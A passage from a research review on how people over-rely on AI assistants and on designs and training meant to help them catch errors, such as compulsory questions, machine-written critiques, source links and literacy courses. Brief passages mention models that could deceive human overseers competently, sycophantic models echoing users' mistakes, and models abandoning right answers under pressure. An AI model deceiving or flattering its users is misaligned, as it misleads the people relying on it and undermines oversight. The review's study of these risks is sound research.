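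Suppose the workshop owner's assistant planned its summary of the contract, and one step was "Take the deadlines from the general terms". If the tool asked her what would happen if this step failed, she could rightly answer, without opening the contract, that she might miss a deadline. If it asked what the step assumed, she might answer that it assumes nothing elsewhere in the contract changes the general terms, and then she would have something specific to look up.

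Ghosh and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that assumptions are already present in a plan's steps, whereas a what-if question requires users to imagine a different outcome and trace its consequences. They also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while trying each of the two questions and the version without one. Many treated the what-if question as a request to double-check the plan's logic and did not work through an alternative. Both questions often led people back to the source material, which some had barely looked at before, and this may be the most useful effect of requiring an answer.

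Asking both questions worked no better than asking only about assumptions. The researchers suspect that a second question divides people's attention and adds effort without helping them find basic flaws. The what-if question came last, so it may also have distracted people from a flaw they had begun to notice. But the group that got both questions did not differ significantly in over-reliance from either single-question group, so the experiment doesn't show that a second question does harm.

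The seeded errors were all flaws of approach, such as a missing topic or a biased selection. The owner's wrong deadline is a factual error, and an assistant can follow a good plan and still copy a number incorrectly. Asking her to find the clause would probably help her more than asking her about the plan.

### Do people dislike the designs that help them?

The average ratings in the 2021 experiment differed less than you would expect from its abstract. On scales from 1 to 5, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task equally difficult with both. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences were not significant. According to the abstract, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and researchers often cite the experiment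 as evidence that people dislike whatever protects them from the AI's errors.

The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted and liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues take this as a sign that effective designs are unpopular. But a participant who notices that the AI has overlooked a bowl of rice has good reason to trust it less, so the correlation could arise even if everyone used the same design.

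Stronger support comes from the half of the participants who enjoy effortful thinking. They liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, even though the forcing designs clearly helped them. The other half rated both types about equally. The researchers therefore suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might accept stricter designs and gain more from them. The experiment didn't test this, since the strictness of a design made no clear difference to its ratings or its effect.

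Ghosh and colleagues report a different mismatch, in which users found the what-if question more helpful although the assumptions question worked better. Their data hardly support this, because the difference in helpfulness between the two questions was not significant. People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not reduce over-reliance any further. In the interviews, six of the 12 people liked the assumptions question best and four preferred the what-if question. Five would have kept the assumptions question in their everyday tools, three would have kept the what-if question, two wanted both and two wanted neither.

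Some people did find the what-if question especially useful. One said that it "made me think more in depth about how each part connected". Having to type an answer probably contributes to this, because people notice the effort they are making. Another participant called the same question "more mental work than I expected". Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from demanding lessons but thought they had learned more from easy ones. Effort can evidently make a design seem better or worse, so a product team that chose its questions by satisfaction scores could easily choose the wrong ones.

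The timing of a question may affect both its usefulness and its popularity. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) compared three groups of students who received AI hints in programming exercises: one was asked to reflect before getting a hint, one was asked to reflect afterwards, and one wasn't asked to reflect. A question asked beforehand makes people form their own view before the AI can influence it, but it can't mention anything specific in the output. A question asked afterwards can point to a particular line, but by then the user may already have accepted the answer.

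### Compulsory questions every day

Participants spent about 15 minutes on the meal experiment and about an hour on the writing experiment, so neither can show how people respond once they have seen the same question hundreds of times. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), a discussion paper, warns that users may learn to answer such prompts without thinking, much as they stop noticing a notice that never changes. The prompts would then take up users' time without helping them.

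If someone consults an assistant 40 times a day and has to wait 30 seconds each time, the waiting takes 20 minutes a day, or about 80 hours over 240 working days. An employer might accept this for decisions about medicines but probably not for the wording of emails. Users who find the wait too long can switch to a tool without one, but they would lose whatever protection the delay gave them.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. A tool could ask questions when the AI is uncertain, but it would then miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong. It could also ask about specific kinds of content, such as deadlines, prices and doses, regardless of the AI's confidence.

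Some questions are also harder to answer without thinking. In the writing experiment, no answer counted as wrong, so users could continue with a random click. A contract tool could instead ask the owner for the number of the clause that sets the deadline. She would be unlikely to guess it, and if the tool had the contract, it could check that the clause existed and dealt with defects. Answering would take her longer than clicking, which is another reason to reserve such questions for the few lines where a mistake would be expensive.

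Even if people continue to take a question seriously, they may not learn much from it. The discussion paper points out that a professional who reflects only when a tool tells her to isn't necessarily learning to do it on her own. The prompt might even replace her habit of checking. Researchers could test this by making people answer questions for several months, then removing the questions without warning and counting how many seeded errors people still catch.

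## Doubts and counterarguments supplied by the machine

A user who is told to look for errors may have no way to find them. The workshop owner can reread "21 days", but nothing in the line suggests that the contract specifies 14. A compulsory question at least makes her stop. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the question about assumptions may have worked partly because its ready-made answers hinted at what was wrong. Other designs supply such hints on purpose by marking a suspicious passage, linking to a source or giving a reason why the answer could be wrong.

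A hint can show the owner which line to check, or give her something to check it against. "Clause 8.2 may set a shorter period" does both. But the machine can get the hint wrong too, so she has to judge the hint as well as the answer.

### An assistant that argues

Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, wants AI to act as a provocateur as well as an assistant. Besides drafting a report, such an AI would ask where the report's arguments are weak, what it assumes and whether it is worth writing. His example is a historian who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and received a summary of the "general consensus". The summary contained no wrong dates, but it was worth asking whose consensus it was and what sources it came from. Sarkar thinks the system could have raised these questions itself.

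Sarkar argues that people who use AI spend less time producing material and more time judging and combining it, so they need to think critically more often. Research in education has shown that software can help. In one study he cites, a program that periodically asked students questions such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" produced a lasting improvement in their reading comprehension. He admits that such results may not carry over to professionals, who work under different constraints. He also expects constant criticism to frustrate users, and leaves open how many provocations to show and when.

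Sarkar regards catching factual errors as separate work that complements provocations. By his standard, a provocation could therefore succeed by getting a manager to reconsider a plan, even if it didn't help her spot a wrong deadline.

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) then tested the idea in *It makes you think*, using a tool they built for making shortlists from a spreadsheet. The user states a goal, and the tool suggests factors for ranking the rows, each on its own card. Twenty-four people used it to choose either charities for a grant, with priority for children, or bad films for a family film night. For half of them, each card also included a critique of up to two sentences in a yellow box. If a card suggested ranking charities by the amount they had applied for, the critique might be that a larger amount doesn't guarantee a greater impact.

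People who saw provocations made more varied shortlists, but the differences were not significant. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity between two people's lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without for the charities, and 0.55 with and 0.77 without for the films. The two groups used the tool's controls about equally often, and their overall scores for reflection and trust did not differ significantly.

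A few individual questions did show significant differences. People who saw provocations agreed less strongly that they had considered that the AI's suggestion might be wrong (an average of 3.08 out of 5, against 4.08, p = .039), and more strongly that the system "provides security" (p = .003). The questionnaires contained more than 30 questions, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance, but they don't support the idea that provocations made people more suspicious of the AI. A tool that criticises its own suggestions may even give people the impression that somebody is already checking them.

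The best evidence for provocations comes from what people said as they worked. One began to wonder what else they had missed, while others added search terms or a new ranking factor. Drosos and colleagues conclude that provocations can induce critical thinking, and these remarks do show people thinking about the critiques. But the researchers had asked participants to inspect the cards and think aloud, which few people do at work. One participant, already used to ignoring warning text, expected to ignore any provocation that didn't suggest an action.

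The tasks had no correct solution, so the study could not show whether people became better calibrated or better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The variety of the shortlists is a poor proxy for accuracy, because people who picked charities at random would have produced very varied ones.

### Marking the doubtful passage

Readers need less effort to take in highlighting than to follow an argument. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, in which 140 of the firm's research professionals had 70 hours to write and submit two executive summaries based on ChatGPT outputs. One group saw outputs with correct statements, possible errors and omissions highlighted. A second group saw only possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

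The fullest highlighting helped people detect more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Chakraborty says the middle version seemed to strike the right balance between accuracy and efficiency. He gives no figures for the errors caught or the time spent, so readers can't judge that balance. Ten extra minutes for each error caught would be acceptable in a legal opinion but too long for a newsletter. Chakraborty is also Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, so his account is not independent.

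The marks for omissions are the most interesting part of the design, because most other ways of asking users for critique do little to help them notice a missing clause.

The highlighting simulated a hypothetical tool, however, and the experimenters presumably knew where the faults were, whereas a real tool would have to find them. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested could mark only words where the model's uncertainty was high. The Accenture experiment therefore suggests that people use good highlighting, but it is not evidence that software can produce it.

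All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. This shows only that the highlighting didn't change how aware people felt, though Chakraborty takes it as a sign that they continued to overestimate their ability to spot errors. If they learned nothing about the errors, they would probably catch fewer of them once the highlighting was gone.

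### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Many assistants give reasons for their answers, and some add links. Either could help a sceptical user begin to question an answer. To find out which one helps, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictitious assistant called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some included three links to sources, some had both, and some had neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

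The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. They show how often participants would be right if Theta were right half the time, as it was in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| Response included | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants right, Theta right 50% | Participants right, Theta right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
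| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources led them to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. When Theta gave only an answer, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

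The same pattern appears in d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. With only an answer it was about −0.33, so people found wrong answers more convincing than right ones. It rose to −0.17 with an explanation, 0.15 with sources and 0.10 with both. Sources therefore helped people judge better, but only to slightly above zero, the score of someone who can't tell the answers apart.

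The best design also depends on how often the assistant is right. Sources alone gave the best results when half of the answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would do best with both sources and an explanation, because an explanation persuades them to accept more of the assistant's many right answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they didn't, and 19.5% if there were none to open. Even after opening a source, they followed the wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time. That is discouraging because the sources were relevant and mostly accurate, so many must have contained evidence against the answer. People who open sources may also be more careful in general, in which case the sources helped even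 less than these figures suggest.

A source can also influence people who never open it. In the final questionnaire, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. In this experiment, whether an answer had sources was unrelated to whether it was right, though distrusting unsourced answers may be sensible on the web. Outside the experiment, an assistant may cite a page that contains the same mistake as its answer, so opening the link would only make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

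Contradictions gave people another reason for doubt. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't (p = .002). Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

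None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight contradictions. This seems a promising job for a machine, because it can compare two statements without determining which is true. If the owner's summary gave 21 days in a table and "two weeks" in the text below, the tool could mark both. It would miss an error that was repeated consistently throughout the summary.

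### Asking the model how it might be wrong

Users can also ask for doubts themselves. After reading an answer, the owner could type "How might you be wrong?" This works with any chatbot and requires no special design. The model now has to look for weaknesses instead of supporting an answer, so it may mention something that the answer left out. It might reply that special terms sometimes shorten the period in the general terms, which would send her to another page of the contract.

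There is little evidence on how well such requests work. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then answer them again using follow-up prompts. The researchers suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong" and "I think you are wrong. Try again", and also suggested asking for sources or a step-by-step explanation. In 44 of the 47 repeated tasks, people gave the same answer as before. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer.

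People could choose their own prompts, so the study can't isolate the effect of asking how the answer might be wrong. But it shows that a second round of questions can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, although a model can easily repeat a mistake.

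A model asked how it might be wrong will usually give reasons, even if its answer was right, so the owner learns nothing from the presence of doubts and has to look at their content. "The special terms may set a shorter period" is useful because she can check it, whereas "I may have misread the contract" applies to every summary. The wording of the request probably matters too. "How might you be wrong?" lets the model list risks while keeping its answer, whereas "I think you are wrong" puts pressure on it to change the answer. Models sometimes give up a right answer when challenged.

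### Doubts for people who trust too much

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) propose that an assistant should vary what it shows according to how much the user trusts it, because a doubt that helps a trusting user may harm a suspicious one. They tested this with doctors diagnosing from lists of symptoms and graduates answering school science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

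When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high and 8% if their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. Trust seems to have largely shifted the doctors' criterion, the threshold at which they accepted advice, since more trusting doctors accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice.

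The adaptive design is meant to push that threshold back. If a user's last rating was above 8, the assistant gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For instance, it might favour bronchitis but mention how another diagnosis could fit. If the rating was below 5, the assistant gave reasons supporting its answer instead. GPT-4o had written the counterarguments in advance for every possible answer, right or wrong.

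In three experiments, the counterarguments reduced over-reliance when trust was high by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Supporting reasons reduced under-reliance when trust was low by 13% to 31%. Combining the two gave the best overall results in the two experiments that tried it.

Counterarguments helped less when people saw them on every problem. When the AI overstated its confidence, people who always saw counterarguments did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counterarguments less closely when they appear every time. If so, a yellow box on every card may not be the best way to present provocations.

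Counterarguments may help partly because reading them slows people down. In another experiment, simply making users with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance.

These results also call for caution because each group had only 20 doctors or 30 graduates. The main comparisons also cover only moments of high or low trust, and the designs could have changed who reached those levels and when. The groups may therefore have differed at those moments, even though the researchers had assigned people to them at random.

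A product would also have trouble finding the right moments. Participants in the experiments reported their trust after every problem, and they could base it on feedback that users seldom get. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction alone. None scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. Few users would tolerate for long an assistant that kept asking how much they trust it.

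High trust can also be justified. A user may trust an assistant because it is better than she is at the task, and then an extra doubt could only mislead her. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later designs compare trust with the assistant's actual reliability. They also recommend telling users about the adaptation. Otherwise, two partners in the workshop could ask about the same deadline and see opposite arguments, without knowing that the assistant had chosen them to make one partner more cautious and the other less.

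### One more output to over-trust

People who accept an assistant's answers too readily might accept its criticisms just as readily. They could then abandon a right answer because of an invented flaw, or assume an answer is safe because the assistant raised no objection. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this with two tools, one that asks people questions about works of art and one that helps developers think through privacy risks. Novices sometimes treated the tools as experts and may have given their suggestions too much weight. Some knowledgeable users found the challenges condescending or redundant. Both studies were small, and neither measured reliance.

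The objection matters especially for scalable oversight, where people check systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have proposed helping them with, for example, debates between two copies of a model or a model's critiques of its own answers. In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues published tests of two simple kinds of machine assistance under a realistic condition: the people judging the answers knew that the system was usually right, but not always.

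In the first test, 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot before choosing an answer. The researchers chose questions so that the chatbot's usual answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read two machine-written arguments, one for each possible answer.

Those who read the arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. Always accepting the chatbot's usual answer would have scored 75%. When that answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. If there was none, the four-point overall difference would mean a gain of about 16 points on the questions the chatbot got wrong.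 The researchers had not planned this analysis, so another study needs to confirm the result.

The arguments also made people less confident in the chatbot. After the conversation, people who had read the arguments roughly tripled the odds they gave its usual answer, while the others multiplied theirs by five. The readers' stated probabilities were further from the truth on average (p = .006), because the chatbot was usually right and they trusted it too little. The doubts therefore seem to have helped people catch errors but worsened their calibration.

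The transcripts suggest how some people caught the errors. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up with the right answer although the chatbot's usual answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer in that conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work with later models that make consistent mistakes or deceive people competently.

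In the second test, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers written by GPT-4, three quarters of which were right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, if the answer depended on the meaning of a Lojban word, the list might suggest looking up that word.

The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people without them. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate. When it was right, people with the lists moved less towards it. The most likely reason is that the suggestions weren't very good, since experts judged that only about 40% of them would usefully guide a non-expert's research. Another ten people, who did the same research without seeing any AI answers, also got 73% right.

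Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion too. The owner could make the same mistake by checking the supplier's name, the price and the delivery date, finding all three correct, and concluding that the 21 days must also be right.

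These results partly support the objection. Machine-written doubts can make people less confident in right answers, and poor ones can do so without helping people catch errors. But people don't seem to accept every criticism they read. If they did, the trusting users who saw counterarguments in Srinivasan and Thomason's work would have rejected right answers as readily as wrong ones. Their accuracy would probably have fallen, since the simulated AI was right about two thirds of the time or more.

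Like an automatic flag, a doubt is more useful if the machine raises it more often against wrong answers than against right ones. In Srinivasan and Thomason's last experiment, Llama 3.1, a small language model, answered each science question ten times, and its most frequent answer became its advice. When a user's trust was high, the assistant showed, as a counterargument, the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer. If all ten runs agreed, it showed none. Over-reliance at moments of high trust was 42.4% with this design, compared with 56.4% for users who saw no extra arguments. A group of 30 people is too small to show how much of the gain came from choosing the doubts this way, and the method would miss any mistake that the model makes every time.

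The harm from an invented flaw also depends on whether the user can check it. The owner can check a claim that clause 8.2 may set a shorter notice period by reading the clause, and she loses only a minute if it turns out to deal with packaging. But she may have no way to test a confident argument that her 60-day notice period is invalid under commercial law, and could give up a correct figure. A critic that only points her to places in the contract would therefore be safer than one that gives her conclusions, even if both were wrong equally often.

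## Teaching people to catch an assistant's errors

Features that prompt users to doubt an answer reach only the users of assistants that have them, whereas a trained user can question any assistant, including one with no warning notice, source links or automated critic. But "AI literacy" courses teach quite different things, so their effects should differ too.

Suppose the workshop owner spends a morning on a course before her machine arrives. The teacher may tell her that assistants make mistakes and show her a few. That gives her a reason to doubt the assistant but no idea which lines are wrong, so she will probably doubt every line a little more. A better teacher may show her how to check a deadline by finding the clause, comparing the number and looking for a later clause that changes it. This should help her catch more of the errors in the lines she examines. Practice with feedback on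 errors planted in the text can improve the same skill, and if the errors are typical of her assistant, it also teaches her where that assistant tends to fail. If she learns that it copies prices correctly but mixes up deadlines, she can spend her time checking the deadlines.

### A four-minute lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson that mostly told people about AI. In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school read a text about ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 17 of them to read a short general introduction and 19 to read the same introduction plus sections on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The group with the longer text spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it.

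All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each came with a solution by GPT-4o, and half of the solutions were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

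Only the increase in rejected right solutions was significant (p = .025). The d′ for these rates, a measure of how well students told right solutions from wrong ones, falls from about 0.7 to 0.4. On these figures, the lesson made students more doubtful of solutions but no better at judging them.

The sample was too small to show that the lesson had no effect on over-reliance. The figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13 in the share of wrong solutions accepted. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data don't rule one out.

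The increase in under-reliance is also open to question. Students who declined a right answer could no longer give it, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list to stop students from ignoring the advice and solving every puzzle on their own. But a lesson on wise use might well encourage a student to click "no" so that she can work out the answer herself. She would count as under-reliant even if she would have reached the same answer as ChatGPT. Some of the extra rejections may therefore have been attempts to check ChatGPT's answer.

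Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. However, students who took longer over the right solutions also rejected more of them, and the lesson didn't make students slower.

Students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then chose the right answer in only 22 of those cases. In one of the wrong solutions, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and just over half of the students accepted its answer. A reader who checks whether each step makes sense could catch that error without knowing anything about language models.

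Urging people to be suspicious has had similar results. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse as the experiment went on, so suspicion should have become more useful. Urging them to be sceptical still didn't improve people's performance, and tended to worsen it.

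A text can work better if it explains when to expect mistakes. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which over-reliance fell significantly after researchers warned people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Learning to use the tool

Many workplace courses teach people how to get good results from an assistant, which is different from teaching them to catch its errors. A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, suggests that the difference matters. The title refers to the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that look no harder but that it does badly. The 758 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus an overview of prompt engineering, which means writing effective instructions for a model. The overview consisted of videos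 and documents on how to use the tool effectively.

Nearly half of the consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The financial spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
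|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants who got the overview did worst. Both groups with GPT-4 clearly did worse than the group without it, but the gap of about 11 points between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain, since a simple test on the published figures gives a p-value of about .08. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That may be right, since the overview group also finished fastest. Coherence ratings rose as accuracy fell, so a manager reading the advice would have had trouble telling which recommendations were wrong.

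This result is weak evidence against training people to find errors, because the overview wasn't designed to do that. It served its purpose on a separate set of tasks within GPT-4's abilities, where it slightly improved the quality of the work. The danger is that people who learn to get more from a tool may also come to expect more of it. The figures are also dated, since the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and a newer model might solve the brand task.

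*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school that combined lessons on prompting with practice in checking answers. It covered how language models work and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, pupils then received a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

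Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% for 40 pupils who hadn't. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often (74.4% and 79.2%). After accepting a deficient prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3).

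Unlike the Estonian students, these pupils seem to have become more critical mainly where they had reason to, but the evidence is mixed. Their d′ for telling good prompts from deficient ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the untrained pupils, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15). The increase in follow-up questions is much clearer. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop did more to help pupils act on problems they had noticed than to help them notice problems. Untrained pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own tended to get worse results, while trained pupils did not, so knowing what to do after objecting seems to matter too.

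The researchers had to assign whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Noticing that a question lacks information is also different from noticing a wrong date in a finished answer. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, which the owner needs to do with her contract.

Users can also learn to avoid causing the assistant's errors. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that users' mistakes carried over into the AI's responses, making both its advice and the users' final work worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy users' wrong rankings directly, but users' errors still got into its advice. The owner would therefore do better to ask "How long do I have to report a defect?" than "I have 21 days to report a defect,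 don't I?"

### Operators who met failures in training

Researchers in industrial automation tried seeded errors long before chatbots. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the tank levels and gas flows themselves.

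During training, all the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check the system. One group also experienced failures: the aid missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure that the students learned of both misses. For the other group, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The groups were tiny (the percentages appear to mean eight people out of ten and two out of 11), but chance would not easily produce such a large difference. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the students who had only heard about failures had learned from the first miss, during the test instead of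 before it.

On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair. The two groups did about equally badly. Students who had experienced missed alarms checked the system more often while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others did. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, operators who had experienced false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

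People in these experiments learned to watch for the kind of failure they had experienced. Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a person who distrusts only the faulty function can keep using the others. But a course therefore has to include every kind of failure that matters. If the owner practises only on changed dates, she may not notice when a summary leaves out a whole clause.

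About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to refute it, so more practice at looking things up would not have helped them. More generally, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) note that training is a favoured response to over-reliance but doesn't address all of its causes.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts. This is compatible with the spacecraft results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practicing with an aid that always works probably also has a different effect from practicing with one that visibly fails. Still, the finding that experiencing failures reduces one kind of error comes from very small experiments, and the review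 is a good reason not to expect too much of it.

### Practice with feedback on a chatbot's advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people adapt to a language model over several conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Hidden instructions determined which answer the model argued for. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much participants had come to rely on it. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

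With feedback, people followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the good model 38% of the time and the bad one 48% of the time. People needed only a few conversations with feedback to learn that a model was unreliable, but without feedback they didn't notice even when it was always wrong.

People in the experiments learned how far to trust the model as a whole. Someone using a mostly reliable assistant also needs to know which of its answers to reject, and there was little sign that people learned this. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident in their first answer. In the first experiment, after a model had been right four times, a false answer from it persuaded people about as effectively as its answers did in general. Feedback on a good assistant may therefore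 build trust that is justified but makes the assistant's rare errors harder to catch.

Practice with feedback can do more than this. Shaw and Nave's participants became better at judging individual answers when they got both pay and feedback, perhaps because their puzzles contained everything needed to check an answer. This suggests that feedback in a course should include the evidence. "Wrong, the period is 14 days, see clause 8.2" shows the owner how she could have caught the mistake, while "wrong" alone mostly teaches her to trust the assistant less.

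In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people tended to rely heavily on the model at first and less once they saw it make mistakes. A course full of deliberately planted errors could therefore make students trust the real assistant too little.

### Knowing when to trust oneself

To overrule an assistant, a person needs some confidence in her own judgment, preferably earned. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming and believed more in their own abilities relied on AI more appropriately in programming tasks. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, subject experience seems to have helped a little. When people saw only the AI's suggested label and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Neither comparison shows that knowledge caused the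 difference, but an hour on how supply contracts work would plausibly help the owner more than an hour on how language models work.

Confidence can also grow without any improvement in judgment. Colombatto and colleagues let 200 people decide whether to request AI advice while planning events. People who asked for advice tended to have less confidence in themselves beforehand. Afterwards, they had more confidence in the AI, while people who had declined its advice had more confidence in themselves. Each group seems to have taken its own choice as evidence that the choice was right. On-screen text suggested checking important information, and the most complete plan for each event earned $10. Even so, people who took the AI's advice tended to overlook what the researchers had deliberately left out of it.

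Feeling competent with AI is also weak evidence of competence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and people with more AI literacy overestimated theirs more than novices did. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not predict how well they used the chatbot. Asking participants in a training course whether they now feel able to spot errors is therefore a poor way to measure whether they can.

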